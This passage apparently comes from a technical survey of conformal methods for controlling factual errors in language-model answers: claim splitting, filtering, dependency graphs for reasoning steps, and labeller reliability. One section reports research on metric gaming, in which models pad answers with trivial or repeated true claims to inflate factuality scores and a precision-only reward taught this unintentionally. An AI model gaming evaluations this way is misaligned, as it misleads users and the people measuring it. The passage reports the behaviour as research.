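Wagner recommends separate thresholds for whether the question is answerable and whether the answer is correct. The system could answer at most 15% of unanswerable questions and give at most half of the wrong answers the model would otherwise have given. Like Nie and colleagues' measure, these limits don't determine the error rate among the answers given. For Llama 3.1 8B on another dataset, the two thresholds certified both limits and kept 12 of only 16 correct answers (75%), while a single confidence threshold kept 5 (31%). A single score that combined both signals kept 13, but it doesn't allow the two kinds of error to be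 reported separately.

### Choosing between them

Declining makes sense for answers that the system cannot usefully shorten, such as a date, a multiple-choice answer or the result of a calculation. When an answer contains a single claim, deleting that claim is the same as declining, so the main choice is which error rate to control. Users who act on the answers they receive need a limit on the error rate among those answers, which conformal filtering does not provide.

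A model can also make a single uncertain claim vaguer, as in the Brexit example. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) applies this to the uncertain parts of long answers, so the text loses detail instead of whole claims. For example, "Asaph Hall discovered the moons of Mars in the 1870s" may be specific enough for many readers.

Deleting claims suits long answers whose parts are useful separately, such as a biography or a list of facts about a company. The longer the answer, the more correct text the system loses by withholding all of it. But removing one part of a long proof or a computer program can make the rest useless, so declining may be better in those cases.

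A developer can also filter the answer and then decline if the remaining text does not address the question. The filter's guarantee still holds over all questions, but the error rate among the answers given can rise because the withheld replies may be short, true statements. Controlling that rate requires a separate test on the answers that remain after both steps.

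## What counts as a claim, and does the way of splitting matter?

A filter deletes whole claims, so it can remove an error without also removing true statements only if the claim splitter has put them in separate claims. Most splitters are language models prompted to produce "atomic" claims, each stating a single fact. *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (2024) follows Bertrand Russell's logical atomism and defines an atomic claim as an indivisible minimal fact about an individual or a relationship between individuals.

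Almost any fact can be divided further. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) uses the example "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban", which splits into one claim for each state. A splitter could also extract the claims that some state has banned plastic bags, that California has banned something, and that California exists. The definition gives no reason to stop at any of these.

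Splitters differ widely in how finely they divide text. Huang, DeLucia and colleagues (2025), in *MedScore*, ran three of them on the same 300 answers to medical questions and got averages of 28.6, 13.6 and 3.9 claims per answer. The claims can also vary between runs of a single splitter. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, two runs of the same evaluation produced identical claim lists for fewer than half of the responses.

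### Judging a split

Metropolitansky and Larson leave atomicity out of their evaluation and use these properties instead:

- *Entailment*: if the source text is true, the extracted claim must be true.
- *Coverage*: the claims capture all the verifiable information in the text and leave out the rest, such as the opinion that a flag is "iconic".
- *Decontextualization*: the claim can be understood alone and keeps the meaning it had in the text.

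The last is the hardest to judge by eye. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles, in which a host's free-market views clashed with John Smith's support for government regulations. The claim "John Smith supports government regulations" looks complete, but a fact-checker might find that Smith opposes regulating AI or healthcare and mark it false, although the original sentence was true. To catch such cases, they write a second version of each claim with as much context as possible, search for evidence on both versions, and see whether the verdict changes.

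They used this framework to compare their own splitter, Claimify, with three others on 396 long answers from Microsoft Copilot. Claimify first discards unverifiable content, then looks for ambiguous sentences, and only then extracts claims. If the context does not settle what a sentence means, Claimify extracts nothing from it. GPT-4o ran all four splitters and also judged the results, with these outcomes:

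| Splitter | Claims entailed by the source | Verifiable details covered | Unverifiable details left out | Verdict changed by adding context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% | 11.5% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% | 96.9% | 11.9% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% | 26.2% | 12.5% |
| DnD | 89.1% | 92.2% | 19.5% | 13.0% |

VeriScore's claims nearly always follow from the text, but they miss more than two fifths of the verifiable details. DnD covers the most details, but about one in nine of its claims does not follow from the text. All four splitters had trouble with context. Some of the changed verdicts may only reflect differences in what the two searches returned, and the same people designed both the test and the splitter that did best overall. In manual checks, though, Metropolitansky and Larson agreed with 97% of GPT-4o's coverage labels.

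Splitters make fewer mistakes on simpler text. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports a manual check of 410 claims from 15 answers about people, science and geography. Only one claim misstated its source, and 13 (3.2%), or almost one per answer on average, needed context to make sense. *VetScore* (2026) reports minor problems in 11 of 120 passages of veterinary advice, and correcting them barely changed the average factuality score.

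### One sentence, two splits

Suppose one of the astronomy website's calibration answers includes the sentence "Asaph Hall discovered Phobos and Deimos in 1878 at the US Naval Observatory." The correct year is 1877. A coarse splitter returns the whole sentence as one claim, while a fine splitter returns three.

The website scores each claim by how many of five additional sampled answers repeat it. In this invented example, Hall's discovery of the moons appears in all five answers, the observatory in four, the year 1878 in two, and both the year 1878 and the observatory in only one.

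| Split | Claim | Claim score | In fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | The whole sentence | 0.2 | False |
| Fine | Hall discovered Phobos and Deimos | 1.0 | True |
| Fine | Hall made the discoveries in 1878 | 0.4 | False |
| Fine | Hall made the discoveries at the US Naval Observatory | 0.8 | True |

The fraction of true claims is zero with the coarse split and two thirds with the fine one. Listing the two moons separately would raise it to three quarters. The sentence is equally wrong in every case, so factual precision depends on the splitter as well as on the text. Response-level error is the same for every split whose claims together mean the same as the sentence.

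The sentence's calibration score is 0.2 with the coarse split and 0.4 with the fine one. With this kind of score, a long claim cannot recur more often than any of its parts, so a false long claim scores no higher than the false part inside it. Coarse splitting therefore tends to lower the threshold. It also lowers the scores of true claims, so the filter may keep more text or less.

For example, suppose the threshold is 0.2 for the coarse splitter and 0.4 for the fine one, and a new answer correctly says that Christiaan Huygens discovered Titan in 1655 with a telescope that he and his brother built. All five samples name Huygens, four of them also give the year, and one of those four also mentions the telescope. With the fine split, the filter keeps the discovery and the year and deletes only the telescope, which scores 0.2. With the coarse split, the whole sentence is one claim that scores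 0.2, which is not above the threshold, so the filter deletes all of it. If two samples had given the year and mentioned the telescope, both scores would have been 0.4, and the filter would have kept the whole sentence under the coarse split but still deleted the telescope under the fine one.

Both filters can guarantee that at most a fraction α of answers will contain a false claim, because the splitter is part of the procedure in the ranking argument. The splitter can even be random, as long as it works the same way on calibration answers and new ones. The same applies to how failures are handled. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, for instance, describes a pipeline that retries the split up to three times if the software can't read the output, and a developer would need to apply the same rule during calibration.

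Changing splitters after calibration can break the guarantee. If the website calibrated with the coarse splitter and then switched to the fine one, the threshold of 0.2 would let through the claim about 1878, which scores 0.4.

The meaning of the looser guarantee, that at least a fraction a of the retained claims is factual, also depends on the splitter. Mohri and Hashimoto state it for the list of claims rather than the finished text, because the fraction is undefined without a splitter and researchers have not agreed on one.

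### Lost conditions, omissions and half-truths

The strict guarantee still covers only the claims on the list, which may not match what the model wrote. In one of Huang and colleagues' medical examples, the model wrote that *if* certain tests are rare or uncommon, the doctors may recommend a specialist. GPT-4o mini, using a splitting prompt designed for biographies, extracted the claim "The tests are rare." A labeller who marks this claim as false counts an error that the model never made, which can raise the threshold for every answer. If such a claim survives filtering in a new answer, the filtered answer contains a false statement in place of a true sentence.

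Such mistakes were common in the three answers that Huang and colleagues checked by hand. The biography prompt produced 75 claims. Only 14 were valid, and 17 had lost a condition or modifier. A prompt written for medical text produced 39 claims, of which 28 were valid.

A splitter can also miss an error. Suppose an answer says that the American flag has 48 stars and 13 stripes, and the splitter extracts only "The American flag has numerous stars and stripes." The labeller marks this claim as true, so the answer counts as free of errors. Mohri and Hashimoto's method rebuilds the answer from the claims, so the user gets a vague but true statement. If the software instead keeps the original text and cuts only the sentences whose claims fail, the wrong number stays in, and the guarantee does not apply to it. VeriScore found no claims in 15% of Huang and colleagues' medical answers. Software of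 this kind would pass those answers unchecked.

The same distinction matters when a splitter corrects an error. *DecMetrics* (Huang, 2025) gives the example of a splitter that replaces a wrong date of birth with the right one. The correction makes the model look more accurate than it is, and it helps the user only if the software displays the corrected claim.

Even when an answer is split perfectly, the true claims left after filtering can mislead because others have been deleted. In the 2024 experiments, GPT-4's original answer about "John Estes" listed a blues musician, a politician, an American football player and a screenwriter, and included a statement that it was unclear which one the user meant. The filtered answer was true but described only the musician, so a user looking for the football player would not learn that the name was ambiguous.

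The omission can be dangerous in medicine. An answer might say that ibuprofen relieves back pain and that people with kidney disease should generally avoid it. If few of the sampled answers repeat the warning, the warning gets a low score and the filter may delete it. The remaining advice is true, so the answer counts as correct, but entailment doesn't account for what a reader will infer from the absence of a warning.

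Fact-checking researchers have started to treat such half-truths as a separate problem. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) has a label for cases where evidence supports a claim locally, but missing conditions or omitted contrary facts defeat that support. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (2025) introduces a test for which GPT-4o mini used summaries of books and television episodes to write misleading versions of the stories while keeping the individual claims correct. A checker that looks at one claim at a time cannot detect these half-truths. The next section covers claims that depend on each other logically, as steps in a calculation do.

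### Putting the claims back together

Labelling each claim only once is enough if merging the surviving claims into prose neither adds nor removes a claim. With M for the merging step, Mohri and Hashimoto write this assumption as

y* ⇒ M(c₁, …, cₘ) if and only if y* ⇒ cᵢ for every i.

In words, the reference supports the merged text exactly when it supports every claim on the list.

A language model can easily violate the assumption when it merges claims into fluent prose. Two of the surviving claims about Titan were that it is Saturn's largest moon and that it has a thick atmosphere. The model might write that Titan has a thick atmosphere *because* it is Saturn's largest moon, which adds a causal claim that nobody has scored or labelled. That claim is also doubtful, since Ganymede is larger and has almost no atmosphere. Or the model might shorten "Saturn's largest moon" to "the largest moon",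 which would restore the false claim that the filter had deleted. Words such as "then", "however" and "as a result" can also add claims about order, contrast or cause.

Mohri and Hashimoto instruct GPT-4 to use only the surviving claims when merging them, but it may not do so. If merging introduces a false statement into a fraction m of answers, the response-level error rate can be as high as α + m. For example, with a target of α = 10% and merging errors in 2% of answers, up to 12% of answers could contain a false statement.

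Showing users the bare list of claims would remove this source of error, because they would read the text that the filter scored. Mohri and Hashimoto suggest displaying the list alongside the prose so that users can check the prose against it. A list is less pleasant to read, and every claim on it must make sense alone. It also doesn't restore warnings that the filter has deleted.

### How finely should a splitter cut?

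The best size for a claim depends partly on the system that checks it. Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, measure size by

atomicity = log₂(number of pieces of information),

so a claim with one fact has atomicity 0, one with two facts has 1, and one with four has 2. They took single-fact claims from ChatGPT and Perplexity biographies and merged them in pairs, again and again, up to atomicity 4. They also split the single facts into partly trivial claims such as "String exists", which they assigned an atomicity of −1.

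For each claim size, they measured several verifiers' confidence, defined as the gap between the probabilities a verifier gave to "true" and "false". The size at which confidence was highest depended on the verifier. With retrieved evidence, Llama 3 8B was most confident about single facts, while a smaller model trained for fact-checking was most confident about claims with four facts.

Lu and colleagues then trained a small network to decide when to split further, using the gain in confidence as its reward. On claims with two or four facts, confidence rose by an average of 0.07 over existing splitting prompts, on a scale from 0 to 1. Accuracy rose by 0.12 on the Perplexity claims, but on the ChatGPT claims confidence rose without a matching gain in accuracy. For ChatGPT claims with four facts, accuracy was lower than with any of the four existing prompts under all three verification methods,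 so a split that raises confidence can make the verdicts less accurate.

In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026) instead trained Llama 3.1 8B to split text into claims, rewarding it for correct verdicts and for the quality of its claims. They tested it in six settings using macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives true and false cases equal weight. Their splitter averaged 8.1 claims per text and scored 71.8%. The biography prompt averaged 22.9 claims and scored 65.5%, while Lu and colleagues' method averaged 1.7 and scored 65.9%. Lu and colleagues' method ran with different models, so claim size alone may not explain its lower score.

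Sometimes splitting does not help. *MiniCheck* (2024) compared checking claims whole with checking their two to four component facts. Splitting hardly changed GPT-4's accuracy and gave mixed results for specialised checkers, while costing two to four times as much. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) offers an explanation. It found that splitting brought large gains when each small claim came with its own evidence and a reliable label, but could reduce accuracy when the evidence covered only the original claim or the labels were noisy.

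In *TriQua*, Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026) try to keep both detail and context. Their example sentence puts France's population at 64.5 million as of 2026, excluding overseas departments. A fine splitter might produce "France has a population of 64.5 million", which is too low for the country as a whole. A coarse splitter keeps everything in one claim, so a wrong year makes the whole claim false. TriQua stores the population as a core fact, attaches the year and the exclusion as separate qualifiers, and marks each part as supported or not.

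With all five language models tested, TriQua's scores for 157 biographies were closer to human factuality scores than the scores from two other splitters. The advantage was small. With the largest Qwen3.5 model, TriQua's average error was 8.2 percentage points, compared with 8.5 and 9.0 for the other two. The human scores were also based on counts of atomic facts, which probably favours methods that count small units.

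TriQua was designed to score text, and a filter could not safely delete its qualifiers one by one. Deleting "in 1655" from the claim about Titan leaves a weaker statement that is still true, but deleting "excluding overseas departments" leaves a stronger statement that is false. Labelling each part once would miss this error. A developer would have to either label the remaining text at every threshold or make the filter treat such a qualifier and its core fact as one unit, to be kept or deleted together.

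To compare splitters, a developer can run the whole filter with each one on labelled answers from outside the calibration set and measure how much useful text the filter keeps.

### Padding answers with trivial claims

Counting claims also makes it easy for a model to look more factual. In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained two models to write biographies full of obvious facts, or to repeat easy facts in different words. They scored the results with FActScore, which measures the share of supported claims, and again with CORE, which drops claims that follow from one another and favours those that would be hard to guess about an arbitrary person.

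| Biographies | FActScore | With CORE |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, ordinary | 54% | 50% |
| Mistral 7B, obvious facts | 83% | 36% |
| Mistral 7B, repeated facts | 78% | 22% |
| GPT-2, obvious facts | 82% | 1% |
| GPT-2, repeated facts | 35% | 5% |

GPT-2, a far weaker model from 2019, scored 28 percentage points higher than ordinary Mistral biographies by making obvious claims. In another test, Jiang and colleagues altered about half of the supported claims in good biographies to make them false. When they added enough filler, the altered biographies scored higher than the originals.

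Training can unintentionally teach models to add true but irrelevant claims. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), a model rewarded only for precision gained 24.7 percentage points in precision, but its answers won only 43.5% of comparisons with the original model's, partly because some of the facts were less relevant. Adding a reward for relevance raised the win rate to 54.4% and kept most of the gain in precision. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* describes a smaller-scale reproduction of this method in which the reward still rose with the number of true but irrelevant claims. Across the methods that gave long answers, removing claims judged irrelevant lowered precision by 4–7 points on biographies and 11–15 on other factual requests. These are upper estimates because the automated judge also removed many relevant claims.

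Padding an answer with trivial true claims does not help a model meet the strict conformal guarantee, because the answer's calibration score depends on its highest-scoring false claim, which the added claims do not change. Padding can help a model meet the looser guarantee. For example, an answer with two true claims and two false ones is 50% factual, and adding six trivial true claims would make it 80% factual without correcting either false one.

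Padding also inflates retention, the share of claims the filter keeps. Obvious claims tend to get high scores, so a filter keeps them while deleting the specific details the user asked for. The claim that Donovan Mitchell is a person counts as much towards retention as the claim that gives his position in the draft. Retention figures from different splitters are therefore hard to compare, and a high figure is informative only alongside a measure of whether the answer is still useful.

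## What if one claim depends on another?

The filters described so far score and label each claim separately. This works for a biography, where a date of birth is right or wrong regardless of the other claims. But in a calculation, later steps rely on earlier ones, so deleting a step can leave later statements that are true but unjustified.

*Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a school maths problem. The points (2, −5), (p, −14), (p+2, −17) and (13, q) lie on one straight line, and the task is to find p + q. The steps below are from the paper's example, but the scores are invented. Each score is the share of five further sampled solutions that repeat the step.

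| Step | Statement | Relies on | Claim score | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The second and third points give a slope of −3/2 | The question | 1.0 | Yes |
| 2 | The first and second points give a slope of −9/(p−2) | The question | 0.4 | Yes |
| 3 | So −3/2 = −9/(p−2) | 1, 2 | 0.8 | Yes |
| 4 | So p = 8 | 3 | 1.0 | Yes |
| 5 | The first and last points give a slope of (q+5)/11 | The question | 0.8 | Yes |
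| 6 | So −3/2 = (q+5)/11 | 1, 5 | 0.8 | Yes |
| 7 | So q = −16.5 | 6 | 0.6 | No, q = −21.5 |
| 8 | So p + q = −8.5 | 4, 7 | 0.2 | No, p + q = −13.5 |

Suppose the filter keeps only claims that score above 0.6. It deletes steps 2, 7 and 8, and the other five steps are all true. But step 3 now contains the expression −9/(p−2) with no explanation of where it came from, and p = 8 depends on it. Mohri and Hashimoto's method counts this answer as a success.

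### Keeping the steps that a claim relies on

Rubin-Toles and colleagues propose a stricter standard. An ordered list of claims is *coherently factual* if a reader can deduce each claim from the claims before it, the question and the reference. What the reference may contain depends on the question. For example, it can usually include the fact that √2 is irrational, but not if the task is to prove it. The labeller decides how large a deductive step is acceptable, since a step that is obvious to a mathematician may not be to a schoolchild.

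Applying this standard requires a *dependency graph*, which records which claims rely on which. Rubin-Toles and colleagues had GPT-4o produce one for each solution. A claim's *ancestors* are all the claims it relies on, directly or through other claims, so the ancestors of step 4 are steps 1, 2 and 3.

The filter first deletes the low-scoring claims, then deletes every claim that depends on a deleted one. At a threshold of 0.6, it deletes steps 2, 7 and 8, then steps 3 and 4. Steps 1, 5 and 6 remain. They are correct and justified, but the output no longer includes the value of p because of one low score.

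A better score can prevent this. Rubin-Toles and colleagues combine each claim's own score with the scores of the claims that rely on it, directly or indirectly:

new score = ½ × own score + ½ × median score of the claims that rely on it.

Steps 3, 4 and 8 rely on step 2, and their median score is 0.8, so the score of step 2 rises from 0.4 to 0.6. Only step 8, which scores 0.2, relies on step 7, so the score of step 7 falls from 0.6 to 0.4. The eight new scores are 0.9, 0.6, 0.7, 0.6, 0.7, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. A threshold of 0.5 now keeps all six correct steps and removes both wrong ones.

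### Calibration and the guarantee

An answer's calibration score is defined as before, except that the remaining text must be coherently factual. For the derivation, it is 0.6 with the original scores and 0.4 with the new ones. The usual ranking argument then gives a threshold for which

P(the filtered answer is coherently factual) ≥ 1−α.

This lower bound requires exchangeability but not an accurate graph. Suppose GPT-4o's graph omits step 3's dependence on step 2. With the original scores, a threshold of 0.6 would keep step 3 without step 2, and the labeller would reject the remaining text. The calibration score would rise to 0.8, where only step 1 remains. Inaccurate graphs therefore make the filter delete more text, but they don't invalidate the guarantee. The upper bound on coverage does require accurate graphs.

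The guarantee is this robust only if someone labels the filtered versions directly. To save work, Rubin-Toles and colleagues instead label each step once, assuming that its ancestors are true. A filtered version then passes if it contains no step labelled as wrong and no step with a missing ancestor. Under this rule step 8 counts as correct, because 8 − 16.5 is −8.5, and the filter relies on the graph to delete it along with step 7. If the graph omits a dependency, a filtered version can pass despite the resulting gap, and the threshold may be too low.

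In Rubin-Toles and colleagues' main experiment, thresholds set with the labels that took less work to produce still met their targets when people judged the filtered versions directly. The dependency graphs in that experiment were good. All ten of the GPT-4o graphs they checked met their conditions, but only four of ten by Llama 3.1 70B did. GPT-4o had trouble graphing longer solutions. Its graphs for biographies were nonsensical and contained circular dependencies, presumably because facts about a person's life mostly don't follow from one another.

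### How much of a solution survives

Rubin-Toles and colleagues tested the method on GPT-4's solutions to competition problems from the MATH dataset, using 50 solutions for calibration. The filter kept close to 80% of claims at 90% coherent factuality, and nearly 90% of claims at 85% coherent factuality. In the 2024 experiments, which did not require coherence, reaching 90% factuality on MATH removed only about a tenth of the claims. Mohri and Hashimoto's filter fell short of its targets when coherence was required.

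Two simpler ways of using dependencies did worse. Assuming that every step depends on all earlier steps usually kept fewer claims on MATH, although it did better on word problems from the FELM dataset. Running the ordinary filter and then deleting any step that depended on a removed one produced coherent text, but it removed more than the target required.

A coherent solution can still leave out the final answer. At a 90% target, 64% of the error-free filtered solutions contained the correct final answer, the same share as with the ordinary filter.

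The method keeps little text at stricter targets. Hittesdorf, Salzetta and Cheng (2026), in *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality*, applied it to 202 MATH problems solved by GPT-5 mini. About 81% of the solutions contained no errors, and the average solution had 7.3 claims. With a 97% target, filtering with the repetition-based score kept an average of 0.73 claims per solution.

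Hittesdorf and colleagues improved on this by training the score to keep as many true claims as possible after filtering. Ordinary training methods need quantities that change smoothly, but a filter makes all-or-nothing decisions, so they used a smooth approximation of the filter during training and the original filter afterwards. At the 97% target, the trained score kept 1.76 claims, and coverage was within half a percentage point of the target. At targets from 92% to 95%, it met the target and kept 60–105% more claims than the repetition score. At targets of 98% and above, the filter rejected every claim.

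One solution with 12 correct claims shows why the trained score helped. The solution used Vieta's formulas, which the model rarely used in other samples, so several key steps had a repetition score of zero. Filtering by the repetition score kept none of the 12 claims, while filtering by the trained score kept nine. But much of the trained score comes from a claim's position in the solution and its connections in the graph, so a well-organised argument with false content might score too highly, a risk that Hittesdorf and colleagues acknowledge.

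### Certifying the first part of a solution

In *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes*, Cheung, Veeraraghavan and colleagues (2026) avoid the need for a graph by keeping steps in order until one fails to reach the threshold. The result is a *prefix*, an unbroken run of steps from the start, so no kept step is missing a premise from an earlier one.

In the derivation, the false step 7 enters the prefix only if all of the first seven steps pass. Step 2 has the lowest score among them, 0.4, so that is the calibration score. At a threshold of 0.4, the prefix ends after step 1, because a step must score above the threshold to pass. The prefix method therefore loses steps 5 and 6, which the graph-based filter can keep because they don't rely on step 2.

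Averaged over calibration sets and questions, the prefix contains a step labelled as an error with probability at most α. This guarantee requires whole solutions to be exchangeable, but the steps within a solution can depend on each other in any way. It doesn't cover the steps after the cut or any replacements for them. The steps after the cut may be right, as steps 2 to 6 are here, or wrong, so the user has to check or replace them.

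Cheung and colleagues tested the method on arithmetic expressions and school word problems, using scores based on a model trained to judge individual steps. With a 5% error target, keeping a prefix of each solution retained 97% of the steps in the arithmetic solutions and 82% in the word problems. Keeping or withholding whole solutions retained 96% and 78%.

They then asked four models to finish the solutions. In one word problem, a boy has 90 cards, loses eight and buys 14, and the original solution didn't subtract the eight lost cards. The prefix ended just before this mistake, and a second model completed the solution correctly. Starting from the prefix gave the highest accuracy in five of the eight combinations of model and dataset. Across all eight, the difference in accuracy from the best alternative ranged from −1.2 to +5.5 percentage points.

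When the original solution was wrong, starting from a prefix that included an error lowered the accuracy of the final answer by 20 points compared with starting from the question alone. If the prefix ended at or before the first error, accuracy was about six points higher.

In *Inference-Time Conformal Reasoning with Valid Factuality Control for Large Language Models*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) apply a threshold while the model is still writing, so it never generates the steps after the cutoff. They score the risk of the whole partial solution and stop generation when the risk is too high. For the guarantee to hold, the risk must never fall as the solution grows, or the solution could become unacceptable and then acceptable again. They enforce this by adding a penalty for each step. Finding a penalty that is certain to be large enough would require checking every possible solution,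 so they estimate it from the calibration data.

With a 90% target, coverage was between 90% and 92% on three datasets, but the method kept only 25–35% of the steps. Wang and colleagues also offer the opposite guarantee, that the output includes every true claim with probability at least 1−α. At the same target, the output then contained an average of about 0.5 false claims per solution. This guarantee would suit someone who plans to check every step and mainly wants to keep the correct ones. Stopping early or deleting steps works for written reasoning, but an agent may already have acted on a wrong step (discussed in a later section).

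### Writing new text instead of deleting

The simplest way to complete a filtered solution is to give it back to the model and ask for the missing parts. Rubin-Toles and colleagues tried this on their mathematics problems, where 28% of the original solutions contained an error. The completed solutions had these error rates:

| Target error rate for the filter | Completed from a coherent solution | Completed from an ordinary filtered solution |
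|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 26% |
| 10% | 11% | 17% |
| 15% | 14% | 19% |

Coherent solutions were much more useful starting points for the model to complete. But the filter's guarantee does not cover the text the model adds, and the completed solutions had an error rate twice the 5% target.

*Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* by Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026) selects a complete answer instead of editing one. The model writes 20 answers to a question, and the software randomly picks one of those that score above a threshold. An answer's score is the product of its claim scores, as in Noh and colleagues' method, but here each claim's score is conditional on the preceding claims being true. The "posterior" in the title is a term from Bayesian statistics for a probability distribution updated on new information, in this case that the answer passes the threshold.

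There may be no passing answers, so the software also includes the option of declining, with an initial weight β. If a share s of the sampled answers pass, the software declines with probability

β / (β + (1−β)s).

Emmenegger and colleagues set β to 0.1. If five of the 20 answers pass, the software declines with probability 0.1/0.325, or about 31%. If all 20 pass, it still declines 10% of the time.

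The developer calibrates the threshold on questions with 20 labelled answers each. As in selective prediction, the error rate among the answers that pass can rise with the threshold, so for each threshold the method uses the highest error rate at that threshold or any stricter one. This maximum cannot increase as the threshold rises, so a version of conformal risk control applies.

The guarantee covers the exact text the user receives, because no software edits it afterwards. If declining to answer counts as correct, the probability of a false claim is at most α. This assumes that the questions are exchangeable, the answers are sampled independently, and the software chooses among them in the way described. For a system that generates passing answers in some other way, Emmenegger and colleagues prove the bound only in the limit, as the number of samples per calibration question grows.

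They compared this method with Mohri and Hashimoto's, using answers by Llama 3.3 70B. On MATH, the ordinary filter left many solutions incomplete at targets of 60% and above. With posterior sampling, the solutions users did receive were more often complete as the target became stricter. For biographies, an automated judge rated the sampled versions more highly when it ignored refusals, but preferred the filtered ones when refusals counted. The sampled biographies were also slightly less likely to be entirely true, because the model may not write a single error-free biography of a little-known person in 20 attempts.

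In *Though Language Models Err While They Strive*, Mo, Tan and Zhang (2026) apply self-correction, which rewrites individual steps, to scientific problems. Their software checks each statement against rules such as conservation of energy, has a language model assess it, and compares it with any equations or images. If a statement fails, the model writes a new continuation from the statements that have already passed.

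Mo and colleagues' main theorem is that a coherent part of the finished solution, selected using a dependency graph, is correct with probability at least 1−α if the questions are exchangeable and the software always builds the same graph from the same question and solution. This guarantee can cover rewritten statements, but only if the developer also runs the checks and rewriting on the calibration questions and applies the conformal filter last. The algorithm in their paper for the rewriting loop omits the filter and returns the text once it passes the checks. In another theorem, they state that everything before the first rejected statement is correct, but they assume in the proof that the checks never pass a false statement.

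On physics problems, the full system answered 50.1% correctly, and 91.7% of its output was scientifically valid. GPT-4 alone scored 45.8% and 76.8%, but the full system used a different model, Doubao, so the method may not explain the whole difference. A version without the dependency graph did better on both measures, with 53.1% and 92.1%.

### Answers that combine several documents

Claims can also depend on each other when a question requires several searches. To find out where the discoverer of Titan was born, a system must first identify Christiaan Huygens and then look up his birthplace, The Hague. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* applies ordinary claim filtering to systems that search up to three times and use what they find to write the next query.

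The study scores each claim separately and uses no dependency graph. A filter could therefore keep the claim about Huygens's birthplace, delete the claim that he discovered Titan, and still count as successful. Facts from later searches are also likely to score lower, because the score depends partly on how closely a document matches the original question. A page about Huygens's childhood may not closely match a question about Titan.

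The experiments used 60 questions from each of three datasets, 30 for calibration and 30 for testing, and averaged results over 100 random splits of the same answers. Before filtering, 56–76% of answers had support for every claim, depending on the model and dataset. Filtering with a 95% target raised this to 96–97%, counting empty answers as supported. The ranking argument implies that any claim score would give about 30/31, or 97%, with 30 calibration answers, so these figures are not evidence that the score is good.

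The filters kept between 4% and 31% of the claims at that target. For GPT-4o mini on Natural Questions, about three of the 30 test answers in a typical split had any text left, and 72% of those were fully supported. At an 80% target, 65% of the answers had text left, and 70% of those were fully supported. The stricter target emptied most of the remaining answers without making the others much more reliable. For Llama 3.1 8B on the same dataset, however, the share of non-empty answers that were fully supported rose from 80% to 93%.

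## Who decides that a claim is true?

The threshold controls only the errors that the labeller would have marked, so a filter can meet its 10% target while more than 10% of its answers contain a false claim. The size of the excess depends on who supplies the labels.

### Experts, crowd workers and language models

Even experts make many mistakes when they label difficult claims. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, asked PhD-level specialists to check AI-written research reports on subjects in which they had published. A quarter of the claims were hidden tests with known answers, and the specialists judged 60.8% of these correctly. Four fifths of the tests contained a planted error and the rest were supported claims. The specialists must have misjudged at least 24% of the planted errors, even if they also got every supported claim wrong.

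The specialists did better as reviewers. An AI fact-checker challenged only the labels it disagreed with and supplied evidence, and the specialists ruled on each challenge. After four rounds, their accuracy reached 90.9%. But a mistake that the fact-checker shared with a specialist could remain after every round.

Crowd workers cost less, but their labels were too unreliable for Mohri and Hashimoto. Many later studies use a language model as the judge because it can label thousands of claims cheaply. In *Calibration Is Not Verification*, Rahali, Wang and Liu (2026) calibrated a filter for biographies with labels from GPT-4o, which compared each claim with Wikipedia. They also had GPT-5.1 label 200 claims and compared its labels with human ones. After they reviewed the disagreements and corrected seven of the human labels, the GPT-5.1 and human labels agreed on 85% of the claims.

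GPT-5.1 caught unsupported claims less reliably than the agreement rate suggests. The annotators found 28 of the 200 claims unsupported, and GPT-5.1 passed nine of them, or 32%. The agreement rate implies that it also rejected 21 of the 172 supported claims, or 12%. With only 28 unsupported claims in the sample, its true miss rate could be anywhere from about 18% to 51%. Rahali and colleagues conclude that the real rate of error-free answers may be lower than they report. The human comparison covered only GPT-5.1, so GPT-4o, which supplied the calibration labels, may miss more or fewer unsupported claims.

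### Missing and outdated facts

A fixed reference text makes labels easier to reproduce because every labeller consults the same evidence, but it will leave out many true facts. Rahali and colleagues checked the claims in 125 biographies against a Wikipedia snapshot from April 2023, which supported 41% of the claims, contradicted 5%, and did not settle the other 54%. They counted the unsettled claims as unsupported, although some are presumably true.

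This choice is safe but removes a lot of text. With a 10% error target, the filter kept 3.1% of the supported claims and removed every claim from 60% of the biographies. At the same target, it kept 37% of the supported claims on medical questions, where reference answers from an industry partner's staff supported 89% of the claims. The two tests used different claim scores, so the labels may not explain the whole difference.

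A fact missing from the reference can raise the threshold, as the astronomy website example shows. All three claims in the Jupiter answer were true, so its calibration score was 0. If the reference did not mention the claim that scored 0.99, the labeller would mark that claim as unsupported, and the answer's calibration score would rise to 0.99. The threshold, which is the eighth smallest of the nine calibration scores, would rise from 0.77 to 0.89. The filter would then delete the true claim that Huygens discovered Titan in 1655, which scored 0.86.

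Counting unsettled claims as true would keep more text but would also let through invented details about little-known people, which a reference is especially unlikely to settle. Leaving unsettled claims out of the calibration has the same drawback, because the guarantee would no longer cover them.

References also go out of date. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) examined questions whose answers change over time. By July 2025, an automated web search found answers that no longer matched the references for 24% of these questions in Natural Questions, 37% in TriviaQA and 64% in BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. The search was right about 90% of the time in a manual check, so these percentages are approximate. A 2023 dataset still listed China as the most populous country, although India has overtaken it.

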